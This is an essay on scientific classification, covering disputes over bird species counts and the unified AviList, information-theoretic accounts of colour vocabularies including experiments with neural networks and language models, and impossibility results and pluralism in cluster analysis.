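The interval does not allow for differences between the people judging the specimens. Three of the ornithologists each took a third of the sample, and their averages were 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48. Applied to the whole list, the lowest average would give about 15,200 species and the highest about 22,700, both outside the interval. Some of the gap must be due to chance, since each ornithologist judged different birds. The three sets of results did not differ significantly in statistical tests, but each ornithologist judged fewer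 than 70 birds, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference. Having all three judge the same birds would have been more informative.

Barrowclough and colleagues also made a separate genetic comparison, using published studies of mitochondrial DNA, which birds inherit from their mothers, in 437 species. They counted the groups of neighbouring populations whose DNA formed a separate branch of the family tree, and found an average of 2.4 per species. If each group counted as a species, there would be about 22,000 species worldwide.

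This sample was not random. Geneticists tend to study birds that they already suspect of varying from place to place, which pushes the average up. The average also depends on the mix of tropical and northern birds sampled, because in the Americas it rises from 1.4 groups per species at 50° north to 3.5 near the equator. Barrowclough told The Wildlife Society that he expects the true ratio to lie between 1.97 and 2.4, but the paper describes its estimate as probably a lower bound.

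Barrowclough and colleagues conclude that current lists understate the number of bird species by at least a factor of two. The specimens alone do not establish this, because an ornithologist who counts interbreeding groups and gets 9,159 species may know about the same differences in plumage and regard them as variation within species. The team looked for diagnostic species inside each biological species, so the diagnostic scheme refines the biological one, but they still need a reason to call the finer units species.

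Barrowclough and colleagues' best reason for using finer units is that the choice of unit may affect research that relies on the counts. An earlier study of American birds by Jason Weir and Dolph Schluter, which mostly used pairs of recognised species, found that lineages split and die out faster at northern latitudes. When Barrowclough and colleagues plotted 260 pairs of closely related lineages, whatever their official rank, they found no relationship between latitude and the rate of diversification. They are not sure why the results differ, but they suspect the cause is how diversity was measured. If they are right, biologists who study how lineages form should use the finer units. Biologists still need to know about interbreeding to predict which populations would merge if they met.

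A finer scheme is not always better. Taxonomists have named more than 17,000 subspecies in addition to the original form of each species, but only about half of all subspecies qualify as diagnostic species. Many of the rest divide a gradual change in size or colour at arbitrary points. The diagnostic concept has a similar difficulty, since enough DNA can distinguish ever smaller populations, and at some point its users have to decide which differences to ignore.

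### From four lists to one

For years ornithologists used four different world lists. Almdale (2025), a birdwatcher, gives their totals for 2019: 11,126 species for BirdLife International, 10,896 for the International Ornithological Congress (IOC), 10,585 for the Clements list and 10,175 for Howard and Moore. Neate-Clegg, Blount and Şekercioğlu (2021) compared the four lists in *Ecological and biogeographical predictors of taxonomic discord across the world's birds* and attributed such variation to disagreements about species concepts and how to apply them. According to the University of Utah, where Neate-Clegg was a doctoral student, they found that the lists agreed on most birds, but disagreements in some regions could lead conservationists to overlook species.

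The lists can differ more than their totals suggest. If one list splits a hawk species in two and merges two owl species, and another does the reverse, they will have the same total but recognize different species. Among birds of prey, all four lists agreed on the boundaries of only 453 of 665 species (68%).

Such disagreements are unsurprising on islands, because birds on separate islands seldom get the chance to interbreed. Taxonomists used to treat the thrushes of many Pacific islands as one species. They now recognise 17, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Häätötyranni, rillitavi ja sukkatrogon*.

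In February 2021, ornithologists from 11 institutions began work on a unified list of bird species. According to All About Birds, they met monthly to go through disputed cases. In June 2025 they released the list, AviList, which contains 11,131 species. AviList (2025) reports that the project resolved more than 1,000 disagreements about species.

A taxonomic committee examined every case in which the IOC, Clements and BirdLife lists differed over a bird's rank, order, family or scientific name. For each case it formally debated, it published a summary of the alternatives and its reasons for choosing one. A second group of experts voted on disputes about the correct form of scientific names.

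The main benefit is that data from different projects are now compatible. The IOC and Clements lists no longer change independently. The Red List of threatened species is based on BirdLife's list. EnviroNews Nigeria's *AviList unites world's bird species by providing common language for conservationists* covers BirdLife's part in the launch. Once BirdLife has fully adopted AviList, a researcher will be able to match the Red List with birdwatchers' sightings from the eBird database without checking whether each name covers the same birds. eBird (2025) had 11,167 species after its 2025 update, already close to AviList's total.

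The agreement does not extend to subspecies. AviList explains that these had too many discrepancies to reconcile, so the first edition mostly copied the IOC's subspecies from 2021. For example, it lists no subspecies of the magnificent frigatebird, although recent versions of all three source lists recognise two or three. If the committee decides that a disputed population is not a species, that population joins the unreconciled part of the list. The total of 11,131 does not show which decisions were close, but the summaries include the arguments.

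AviList's managers set up regional groups to propose changes, and AviList (2026) names the American Ornithological Society's committee as the one for North America. The society published its annual update on 20 October 2026, and its *Split Decisions, With a First for Guatemala* (2026) announces that the egret of the Americas is now a separate species, the American egret. AviList's 2026 edition came out the same day and kept a single great egret. According to Birdfolio, AviList's committee is waiting until someone has settled how to classify the egrets of the Old World.

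### Discovery or convention?

Some of the agreement on AviList reflects discoveries. Ornithologists found that eastern and western marsh wrens rarely interbreed, and if the wrens had interbred freely, the case for splitting them would have collapsed. With the egrets, however, the two committees could study the same bills, plumes and calls. They differed over whether to act before the Old World birds had been classified, which no evidence about American egrets could have settled.

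The egret's history also suggests that convention plays a large part. The society's forerunner listed the American egret as a separate species in 1886, 1895 and 1910, but by 1931 American ornithologists had merged it with the Old World bird. The 2026 decision to separate them again drew on better evidence about voice and breeding colours, but nobody attributes these changes in classification to changes in the birds themselves.

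More research would settle some disputes but probably not all. Disagreements about whether a group of birds deserves the rank of species are more common where there has been less research, but disagreements about where one group ends and another begins are not. Norton's advice to look for evidence of social causes in each case is useful because that evidence is fairly good for the egret and poor for the marsh wren.

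### Laws that protect species

The convention matters because most countries protect only species, according to Barrowclough and colleagues. United States law is an exception and also covers subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates. Suppose that 50,000 birds live on a mainland and 400 similar birds live on an island. Losing the island birds would reduce the species by 0.8% if they all belong to one species, but would be an extinction if they belong to two. Vice's *There Are Twice as Many Species of Birds as We Thought* gives the red-bellied pitta as a real case in which treating birds as one species concealed such a risk.

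A new classification can also change which country is responsible for a bird. Guatemala gained its first endemic bird species, one that lives nowhere else, when the society separated the Guatemalan motmot from a more widespread species. The motmots already lived in the dry Motagua valley, but a conservation agency that gives priority to endemic species now has a new reason to protect them.

Some biologists complain of "taxonomic inflation" and fear that promoting subspecies to species will hinder conservation. Barrowclough and colleagues reply that promotion has often brought birds more protection. That may be true, but protection is a poor reason to split a species. If taxonomists split species to protect birds, legislators can no longer rely on the species list as independent evidence of what needs protecting.

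Taxonomists would face less pressure if the law specified the unit it protects. Joel Cracraft, one of Barrowclough's co-authors, told Quartz that there are three kinds of spotted owl. The United States government has listed two of them, the northern and Mexican subspecies, as threatened without having to decide whether they are species. But a law that covers subspecies depends on the list of subspecies, which is less reliable than the list of species.

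### Dupré, Kitcher and the case for a single standard

Since 1981, John Dupré has defended a view he calls promiscuous realism. He thinks there are many ways to classify living things, that they cut across each other, and that several of them pick out real similarities. Which one to use depends on the purpose, which need not be scientific, so a cook's categories can be as legitimate as a botanist's. "Bird of prey", for example, covers both hawks and falcons, which have hooked bills and strong talons, although falcons are more closely related to parrots than to hawks. Someone studying hunting behaviour can use this category and someone studying ancestry can avoid it without either being wrong about the birds.

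In 1984, Philip Kitcher proposed a narrower pluralism that allowed only groupings based on relationships that matter to biology. He argued that biologists need several species concepts because some of their questions are about the history of lineages and others are about current processes, such as gene exchange. On either philosopher's view, counts of 9,159 and 18,043 can both be correct because they are counts of different things.

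Critics object that this kind of pluralism permits any grouping at all, even birds whose English names begin with W, a category useful to anyone compiling an index. Pluralists answer that a good category must support further conclusions. If one warbler eats insects, we can reasonably expect another to do the same, but we can't infer what waxwings eat from what a woodpecker eats. Kitcher can add that biologists have no interest in first letters. The W birds also fail Franklin-Hall's test, under which a natural kind must also serve inquirers with somewhat different aims.

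This answer rules out the silly groupings and some serious ones. A pluralist can reject a subspecies that is only one part of a gradual change in colour, because a different part would have been just as good. But the answer gives no reason to prefer the biological concept or the diagnostic one, since both support plenty of conclusions. Pluralists would say that it shouldn't. The philosopher David Hull worried that they give up too soon, because scientists who believe in one right concept have a reason to keep looking for it. Ornithologists have been looking for a long time, though, and have mainly learned what each concept is good for.

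Biologists who want a single standard usually give practical reasons. Les Christidis, who chaired the group that built AviList, told All About Birds that if conservation agencies use different names, money may go to the wrong places and people may be confused about what needs protecting. Marshall Iliff, who leads eBird, similarly says in Down To Earth's *AviList* that people trying to protect birds worldwide need data that match. These are good reasons to have one list, just as there are good reasons for everyone to drive on the same side of the road, but they would apply almost as well if the committee had chosen 10,000 species or 18,000. Barrowclough and colleagues, by contrast, think the diagnostic concept should be the standard because it gives a truer picture of evolution.

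A pluralist can accept AviList for law and record-keeping and still use other units to study evolution, but the choice of standard affects what later researchers can do. eBird could now relabel a ten-year-old report of a great egret in Brazil as an American egret from the location alone. But someone studying only western marsh wrens can't use a report from a Saskatchewan marsh where both kinds nest unless the observer noted the song. A database can avoid some of this loss of information by recording two classifications separately, provided that observers noted enough detail.

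## How many colour words a language needs

Ornithologists often argue about how finely everyone should divide birds. People argue less about colour words. English has eleven basic ones and some languages have three, but few people would call either number a mistake. A theory from 2018 offers a mathematical reason for this tolerance. It implies that coarse and fine colour vocabularies can be equally efficient, although most conceivable vocabularies are not efficient.

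### The World Color Survey

In 1969, after studying 20 languages, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay claimed that basic colour words in all languages draw on the same eleven categories, and that languages acquire words for them in a partly fixed order. Critics replied that the sample was too small, and that Berlin and Kay had interviewed speakers around San Francisco who all knew English. *World Color Survey*, by Kay and Cook, describes the larger study that began in 1976 to test the claims. Fieldworkers interviewed an average of 24 speakers for each of 110 unwritten languages from 45 families.

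Each speaker named 330 colour chips. Of these, 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each as saturated as possible, and the other ten ran from white through grey to black. Fieldworkers showed the chips one at a time in a scrambled order and asked for a short name. They then laid out the whole palette and asked for the best example of each word.

A language with three colour words usually has one for light colours, one for dark colours and one for reddish colours (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013, *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*). Languages with a few more words may separate yellow from red, or black from green and blue. Languages with six typically have words for white, black, red, yellow, green and blue. English adds brown, pink, purple, orange and grey. Larger vocabularies therefore tend to subdivide the categories of smaller ones,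 though only roughly, since speakers disagree about colour chips near the boundaries.

The linguistic anthropologist John Lucy objected that investigators in this tradition decide for themselves which colour a foreign word counts as, so they are bound to find universals. Kay and Cook describe a statistical test that answers this objection. Researchers shifted each language's naming pattern around the hues by a random amount, repeating this for the whole survey 1,000 times. The real categories clustered more tightly across languages than those in any of the shifted surveys.

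A few languages break the general pattern, and speakers of the same language may not share a scheme. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that speakers of Hadzane, a Tanzanian language, named only about half of 23 colour samples on average, and that together they gave the typical sample about eight different names. Even so, 74% of the groups of colours that an individual called by one name fell entirely within one of the universal categories.

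### Complexity and accuracy

*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) treats a colour vocabulary as a way of compressing information. A speaker chooses a word for the colour they have in mind, and a listener has to work out the colour from the word. If a language had a single word for all colours, speaking would be easy, but the listener couldn't tell which colour was meant. A separate word for every shade would solve that problem but make the vocabulary demanding to use.

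They measure both the burden and the benefit in bits of mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and two bits settle a question with four.

The complexity of a vocabulary is the mutual information between the speaker's meaning *M* and the word *W*:

I(*M*;*W*) = Σ p(*m*) q(*w*|*m*) log₂[q(*w*|*m*)/q(*w*)].

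Here p(*m*) is how often speakers need to express the meaning *m*, q(*w*|*m*) is the probability that they use the word *w* for it, and q(*w*) is how often they use *w* overall. The sum covers every pair of a meaning and a word.

Accuracy, I(*W*;*U*), is the mutual information between the word and the colour *U*. It differs from complexity because people cannot perfectly distinguish similar colours, so the model represents a speaker's meaning as a probability distribution over several colours.

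The best vocabulary minimises

I(*M*;*W*) − β I(*W*;*U*),

where β is the value of a bit of accuracy relative to a bit of complexity. This is the information bottleneck, a general method of compression from 1999. The words are the bottleneck, since everything the listener learns about the colour has to pass through them.

Suppose a shop sells red, orange, green and blue yarn in equal amounts, and the light is poor. A speaker looking at red yarn thinks it is 80% likely to be red and 20% likely to be orange. She confuses orange with red, green with blue, and blue with green to the same extent, but never confuses a warm colour with a cool one.

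With only the words "warm" and "cool", the complexity is 1 bit, because the word narrows four equally likely meanings to two. The accuracy is also 1 bit, because it narrows four colours to two. With a word for each colour, the complexity is 2 bits. But a listener who hears "red" can be only 80% sure that the yarn is red, which leaves

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

of uncertainty. The accuracy is therefore 2 − 0.72 = 1.28 bits. Going from two words to four adds a full bit of complexity but only 0.28 bits of accuracy.

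| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 2 | Score at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.28 | 1.36 | −0.56 | −4.4 |

Lower scores are better, so one word is best at β = 0.5, two at β = 2 and four at β = 5. The best of these three vocabularies changes at β = 1 and again at about β = 3.6. Nothing about the yarn determines β, which acts like the weights that combine two scientific goals into one score.

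Vocabularies with fuzzy boundaries can do better still. At β = 3.5 the best vocabulary has four words, but the speaker uses the neighbouring colour's word about one time in ten. Its score is −2.58, compared with −2.50 for two words and −2.47 for four words used strictly. Plotting the complexity and accuracy of the best vocabulary for every β gives a curve, which shows the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity.

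The curve bends because perception is imprecise. If the speaker were certain of each colour, as in good light, accuracy would equal complexity and the score would be (1 − β) × complexity. The best number of words would then jump from one to four as β passed 1.

Many vocabularies fall well below the curve. Suppose one word covers red and green and another covers orange and blue. The complexity is still 1 bit, but the accuracy is only 0.28, because a listener who hears either word cannot tell warm from cool. At β = 2 this vocabulary scores 0.44, worse than having a single word. So vocabularies with the same number of words can differ greatly in efficiency.

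### How close real languages come

The full model places the survey's 330 chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colours in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the curve and found the β at which each language came closest to the optimum. The average shortfall was 0.18 bits, at an average β of 1.03. Words are worthwhile only when β exceeds 1, so accuracy carries only slightly more weight than simplicity in these languages.

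A small shortfall is not impressive by itself, because even a vocabulary that assigns words to chips at random has one. Such a vocabulary tells the listener almost nothing and lies near the bottom of the curve, close to the language with one word. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore compared the real languages with artificial ones that were also informative. They made 39 variants of each language by shifting its whole naming pattern along the chart of hues, which moves the boundaries but keeps the number of words the same. In 93% of cases, the real language was more efficient than all its variants. They also generated 1,800 vocabularies of three to 20 words, with each word covering a random patch of colour space, and these had an average shortfall of 0.33 bits.

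Complexity also captures differences that a count of words misses. Agarabi and Dyimini, two of the surveyed languages, each have six main colour categories. Dyimini is more complex because its speakers have a clear category for blue, while speakers of Agarabi agree much less about blue. The theory accounts for such cases because a new category on the curve starts faint and becomes distinct as β increases.

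The theory's predictions are worst for the simplest languages. It implies that yellow should emerge first, followed by black, white and red, but the simplest surveyed languages have black, white and red without a dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues attribute this error to the chips' irregular distribution in CIELAB. When they used a different map of colour space, languages were about as close to the curve as before, but red emerged much earlier.

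The curve also depends on how often people need to talk about each colour, which nobody has measured for these languages. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated it from the naming data, using the average across languages. Because this risks circularity, they tested the model on languages left out of the estimate. When they instead assumed that people need every chip equally often, the average shortfall rose from 0.18 to 0.24 bits, and a measure of the mismatch between predicted and actual naming patterns roughly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.39. Estimating need from the colours of objects in photographs gave results similar to those for equal need. The evidence that languages lie near the curve is fairly robust, but the evidence that the theory predicts their particular categories depends more on how need is estimated.

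### Neural networks that invent colour words

The theory does not explain why a language lies at one point on the curve instead of another. As Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, a language with one word for everything is efficient by this standard, and so is one with a separate word for every chip. Real languages occupy only a short stretch of the curve near the simple end.

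They trained pairs of neural networks to play a guessing game. One network received one of the 330 colours and sent one of 1,024 possible words. The other received the word and two colours, and had to choose the right one. Training rewarded correct guesses and did not penalise complicated vocabularies. In the 60 successful games, the networks' vocabularies were about as efficient as human languages. Their complexities were between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, within the human range.

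In at least one version of the game, a finer vocabulary improved the results. A vocabulary that the researchers built with a clustering algorithm allowed every round to be won, at a complexity of 3.75 bits. The best pair of networks won 98.8% of rounds at a complexity of only 2.68 bits, giving up a little success for a much simpler vocabulary.

Chaabouni and colleagues think the reason is that the networks had to use discrete words. When training allowed smoother signals, in effect blends of several words, the vocabularies became more complex, and with the smoothest signals they also became clearly less efficient. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* reports a similar balance of complexity and accuracy in a game where the listener had to reconstruct the colour from the word alone.

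Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that efficient colour naming is a general property of discrete communication and does not depend on specific features of human biology. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the networks received colours as positions in CIELAB, which approximates human vision. Human biology therefore still influenced which colours they treated as similar. The researchers also analysed only pairs that won at least 95% of rounds, which excludes vocabularies too coarse for the game. But this cannot be the only reason very coarse vocabularies are missing, because the networks used at least three words even when two would have been enough to win every round. The researchers could not explain this result.

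### Learning without communication

Efficient vocabularies can also arise when nobody is trying to communicate. Xu and colleagues simulated in the laboratory how languages pass from one generation to the next. They showed a participant six example colours for each made-up word, then asked the participant to name all 330 chips. A sample of those answers became the next participant's examples, and so on for 13 generations. If every learner has the same biases and reasons in a certain idealised way, such a chain eventually reveals those biases.

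The chains started from random vocabularies of two to six words. By the fourth generation, the vocabularies resembled the surveyed languages about as closely as those languages resemble each other. Shifting the categories along the hues made the match worse, so tidiness alone does not explain the resemblance. All the participants spoke English, which may have influenced the results, although their vocabularies remained quite different from those of people who sorted the chips with six English colour words.

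Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, simulated 50 learners for each surveyed language. The learners began with, in effect, a single word and stayed close to the curve as they learned more. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that learning alone could make colour vocabularies efficient, provided that learners generalise from one colour to another as speakers do. Their simulation builds in much of that agreement, because the learners and the curve are both based on the same map of colour space.

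If learning biases alone can produce efficient vocabularies, efficiency could be a by-product of how people learn rather than the reason vocabularies take the form they do. But the two explanations are compatible. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, conclude that learning and communication together are a plausible route to efficiency. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* adds that each language's history can constrain how it develops. That might help explain why communities with similar eyes and needs have different colour vocabularies.

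### Tests with language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, gave 39 language models the World Color Survey's colours, as red, green and blue values or as images, and had them choose English names. Many matched English speakers' naming poorly, often using a simpler system. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to the English pattern. Some others produced categories more like those of languages in the survey.

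Imel and Zaslavsky then repeated Xu and colleagues' experiment with four of the better models. They used made-up words and did not tell the models that the numbers represented colours. In all four, random vocabularies moved towards the curve, covering most of the distance within about four generations. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full human range of complexities, while the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models settled on simple vocabularies. Imel and Zaslavsky suspect that these models had trouble generalising from dozens of examples in a prompt. If so, newer models might cover more of the range.

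They argue that the models are biased towards efficiency and are not just imitating colour words in their training data. The made-up words are good evidence for this, but red, green and blue values are common online, and a model might recognise them as colours without being told. All the models named colours poorly from CIELAB coordinates, which are presumably rarer. In a separate test with circles that differed in size and spoke angle, Gemini 2.0 had difficulty when the circles were given as pairs of numbers, but developed regular categories when it was shown pictures.

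*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models that process images converge on 21 common colour terms rather than the eleven basic categories. Some models use only core words, while others add words for lightness to make finer distinctions. They also sometimes name the same colour differently on different objects.

### Efficiency and truth

The curve gives little support to the realist view that languages are discovering the real divisions between colours, because it depends on how colours look to people and how often people mention them. A species that saw ultraviolet light would need a different map of colours and have a different curve, but neither that species nor humans would be mistaken about the light.

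Speakers of languages at different points on the curve need not disagree about any chip. If a language has a single word for red and yellow, an English speaker can translate it roughly as "red or yellow". Translating "yellow" into that language takes a longer phrase, perhaps "the colour of ripe bananas". Its speakers can still see and describe the difference between red and yellow, though it is harder for them to describe it briefly.

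A community's needs might favour one point on the curve, but the theory includes no independent measure of those needs. Zaslavsky and colleagues choose β for each language by finding where its vocabulary fits best, so a high β is not separate evidence that its speakers need fine distinctions. Chaabouni and colleagues varied need directly by changing how similar the two colours in the game could be. Games with more similar colours led to more complex vocabularies, but the trend was gradual, and no two settings differed significantly. To test the idea in people, researchers would have to measure how often speakers need to tell similar colours apart, then check whether communities where this need is more frequent have more complex vocabularies.

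## Grouping data when no number of groups is correct

In cluster analysis, a computer looks for categories in data when nobody has named any. Researchers use it to look for species, diseases, types of customer and types of cell. The input is usually the distance between each pair of items, and the output is usually a partition, which puts each item in exactly one group.

Six points lie on a line at 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21. Single linkage, a clustering method, links any two points no farther apart than a chosen limit and treats each set of points connected by links as a group. With a limit of 2, it gives three groups: {0, 1}, {4, 5} and {20, 21}. With a limit of 5, it also links 1 to 4, which leaves two groups: {0, 1, 4, 5} and {20, 21}. The three groups subdivide the two, and the six numbers alone give no reason to prefer either limit.

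Statistical rules for choosing the number of groups may disagree too. Kłopotek and Kłopotek's *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) mentions two that researchers use with k-means, a popular method that keeps points close to the average of their group. Both use the share of the points' variance that the groups account for. Here two groups account for 96.1%, three for 99.7% and four for 99.8%. Researchers who stop as soon as the share passes 90% get two groups, while those who look for the number after which the improvement drops most sharply get three. Going from one group to two raises the share 27 times as much as going from two to three, which in turn raises it 32 times as much as going from three to four.

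### Kleinberg's theorem

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no method can avoid trouble of this kind entirely. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers a method *f* that turns any table of distances *d* into a partition *f*(*d*). The distances only have to be positive between different items and the same in both directions. He states three conditions that a good method might be expected to meet:

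- Scale invariance: changing the unit of measurement makes no difference, so *f*(α*d*) = *f*(*d*) for every α > 0.
- Richness: every partition is possible, so for each partition Γ there is some *d* with *f*(*d*) = Γ.
- Consistency: strengthening the groups does not change them. Suppose *f*(*d*) = Γ, and *d′*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) whenever *x* and *y* are in the same group of Γ, and *d′*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *d*(*x*, *y*) whenever they are in different groups. Then *f*(*d′*) = Γ.

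A method can meet any two of these conditions but not all three. With single linkage, for example, each rule for when to stop linking violates a different condition.

| Rule for stopping | Result for the six points | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at three groups | Three groups | Richness: it never returns two groups |
| Link only within a distance of 2 | Three groups | Scale invariance: in units a tenth as large, all six points end up separate |
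| Link only within a tenth of the largest distance | Three groups | Consistency: moving the last pair out to 40 and 41 merges the first two pairs |

To prove the theorem, suppose a method met all three conditions. By richness, it puts every item in a separate group for some table of distances *d*₁, and all the items in one group for another table *d*₂. Multiplying the distances in *d*₁ by a small enough positive number α makes the largest of them no bigger than the smallest distance in *d*₂. By scale invariance, the method still separates all the items in α*d*₁. But shrinking distances inside the single group of *d*₂ can also produce α*d*₁, so by consistency the method must put all the items in α*d*₁ in one group, which is a contradiction.

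This proof uses two extreme partitions that hardly anyone wants, but excluding them would not remove the conflict. Suppose a scale-invariant and consistent method returned the three groups above for one table of distances and the two groups for another. Rescale the first table until its largest distance equals the smallest distance *m* in the second. Then make a new table with tiny distances within each pair, a distance of *m* between the points of the first two pairs, and huge distances to the last pair. The new table strengthens both the three groups of the first table and the two groups of the second, so the method would have to return both. The same argument works whenever one partition refines another, so the three conditions conflict over how finely to divide the data.

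### Which condition to give up

Many critics blame consistency. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that strengthening a group can create new groups inside it. Suppose a method divides the six points into {0, 1, 4, 5} and {20, 21}, and the points then move to 0.99, 1, 4, 4.01, 22 and 23. No distance within either group has grown and no distance between them has shrunk, so consistency requires the same two groups. But the first group now consists of two tight pairs, and the gap between them is 300 times as wide as the gap within each.

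Kłopotek and Kłopotek found the same problem in a larger example. They drew points from eight overlapping clouds and grouped them with k-means, choosing the number of groups after which adding another improved the fit much less. This rule correctly gave eight groups. After they moved the points in a way that consistency allows, it gave two, with a weaker case for four. K-means violates consistency, which is a reason to doubt that every good method must satisfy it.

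Kleinberg also considered a weaker condition, which lets the new partition subdivide the old groups. A method can satisfy both this condition and scale invariance if richness no longer requires the partition that puts each item in its own group. One such method links points within a fixed multiple of the smallest distance. This removes the contradiction, but someone still has to choose the multiple, and for the six points a multiple of two gives three groups while a multiple of four gives two.

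In *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, Bosagh Zadeh and Ben-David (2009) keep consistency and relax richness. The user supplies the number of groups, *k*, and the method only has to be able to return every partition into *k* groups. Single linkage and a method that minimises the total distance within groups then both meet all three conditions, so the conditions do not determine a unique method.

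Bosagh Zadeh and Ben-David add two more requirements so that only single linkage qualifies. The method may use only the order of the distances, not their sizes, and only the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For the six points, the links in this tree have lengths 1, 3, 1, 15 and 1. Single linkage cuts the longest link to make two groups, and the two longest to make three. They think single linkage suits data such as folk tales that people have copied many times with small changes. Two very different versions may still belong together because a chain of similar versions connects them.

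Their reply is a good answer to the charge that the theory of clustering is contradictory, and it fits practice, since most popular methods already take *k* as an input. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to find features inside language models also choose how many features to look for. But the reply does not help someone who wants to know whether the six points form two groups or three, because they have to choose *k* before running the method.

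### Keeping several levels

Kleinberg's theorem does not show that all partitions are equally good. Hardly anyone would group 0 with 20 and 1 with 21, for example. The theorem also does not show that a method is defective if it violates one of the conditions. A bus company that expects passengers to walk at most 2 kilometres between stops needs a fixed distance limit, so it does not need scale invariance.

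The theorem's three conditions conflict even when computing time is not a limit, as with six points, where a computer can check all 203 partitions in an instant. Computing time is a separate obstacle, because finding the best partition may be impractical even after someone has chosen a measure of quality. *Universal NP-Hardness of Clustering under General Utilities* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also lead to fast methods for a large class of other problems, where none is known.

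Most importantly, the theorem applies only to methods that return a single partition. A hierarchy can contain {0, 1, 4, 5} as well as {0, 1} and {4, 5}, because these groups are nested. Kuroda and colleagues restate the conditions so that a partition counts as returned if all its groups appear somewhere in the hierarchy. Strengthening a partition must then preserve its groups, but new groups may appear inside them. They prove that uncountably many methods, including a version of single linkage that handles ties evenly, satisfy all the restated conditions.

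Some of these methods score a group by dividing the largest distance between any two of its members by the smallest distance from any member to a point outside the group. A low ratio means the group is compact and well separated.

| Group | Largest distance inside | Smallest distance to an outsider | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| {4, 5} | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| {0, 1, 4, 5} | 5 | 15 | 1/3 |
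| {20, 21} | 1 | 15 | 1/15 |

The method keeps every group whose ratio is below a threshold. If the threshold is the same for groups of all sizes, the hierarchy includes both levels of the first four points or neither. By this measure, neither level is better than the other.

With a hierarchy, researchers can postpone choosing a level, but they still have to choose a method. Kuroda and colleagues show that two methods can meet all their conditions and still return groups that overlap without being nested, so no single hierarchy can contain both sets of results. There is therefore no finest method that includes all the others. Kuroda and colleagues also prove that any finite collection of these methods agrees on groups that are far enough apart. This supports a modest kind of realism, since some groups do not depend on which method in the collection one uses. But the separation required depends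 on the collection, and the only groups that every acceptable method returns are single items and the whole set.

### Hennig on true clusters

The statistician Christian Hennig thinks researchers should stop looking for a universally best method. In *What are the true clusters?* (2018), he argues that there are true clusters only relative to an aim and a context. Suppose the six points are houses along a road, with distances in kilometres. A council needs three postboxes to put every house within 1 kilometre of one, but only two clinics to put every house within 3 kilometres of one.

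Hennig lists 13 properties people may want clusters to have. They include small distances within clusters, wide gaps between clusters, a central item that represents each cluster well, stability when the data change slightly, and similar cluster sizes. Some of these conflict. A long, dense band of points has no gaps, but its ends may be far apart. Someone who wants to show users one typical picture from each group of images should split the band, but someone tracing a species that has spread along a coast should probably keep it whole.

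More data would not remove the conflict. Hennig describes a probability distribution made by adding five bell-shaped components. Two of them share a centre, so the distribution has only four peaks, and the areas where its density exceeds a suitable threshold form three separate regions. Dividing the distribution into five groups by k-means produces groups that do not match the five components. Someone who knew the distribution exactly could still defend three, four or five clusters, and two different sets of five.

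Hennig separates realist aims, such as discovering species, from constructive aims, such as dividing customers into convenient segments. Researchers with realist aims also have to make decisions, because a real division may not show up as a cluster in their data. For example, men and women may give much the same answers to an attitude survey. There can also be several real divisions to choose from. Marx defined social classes by who owns the means of production, but one can also define them by education, wealth or who associates with whom.

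Hennig therefore asks researchers to state what they want the clusters for, which properties the clusters should have, and how their measurements relate to the divisions they care about. He also asks them to justify their choice of variables, distances and method. A teacher who groups students by their marks in science will get different groups from one who uses marks in the humanities, and no automatic procedure can determine which groups the school needs. If researchers change their aims after seeing the results, he recommends checking the new clusters on fresh data.

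He bases this advice on constructivism, the view that people construct their categories under constraints from a reality they do not control, and on Chang's pluralism. A realist could accept the advice without accepting either view. An ornithologist who is sure that interbreeding defines species still has to decide how much genetic difference between two populations is evidence that they do not interbreed. The harder problem is that people often do not know their aims precisely. Hennig reports that researchers he has advised often discover what they wanted only when they see clusters they cannot use.

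### How many types of cell are in a mouse's brain?

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) faced these choices when they built the mouse brain atlas described in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*. They measured gene activity in about 7 million cells, kept the roughly 4 million with good enough data, and sorted these into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters, with each level nested inside the one before.

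They first found the clusters, using software that kept dividing the cells as long as at least eight genes clearly distinguished every pair of clusters. A gene counted only if it was active in at least 40% or 50% of the cells in one cluster, depending on the measuring technique, and the proportion in the other cluster was more than 70% lower. The difference also had to pass tests of size and statistical significance. The team later relaxed the standard for some cells in the hindbrain and some supporting cells, because the clusters of these cells missed differences that were apparent from their locations.

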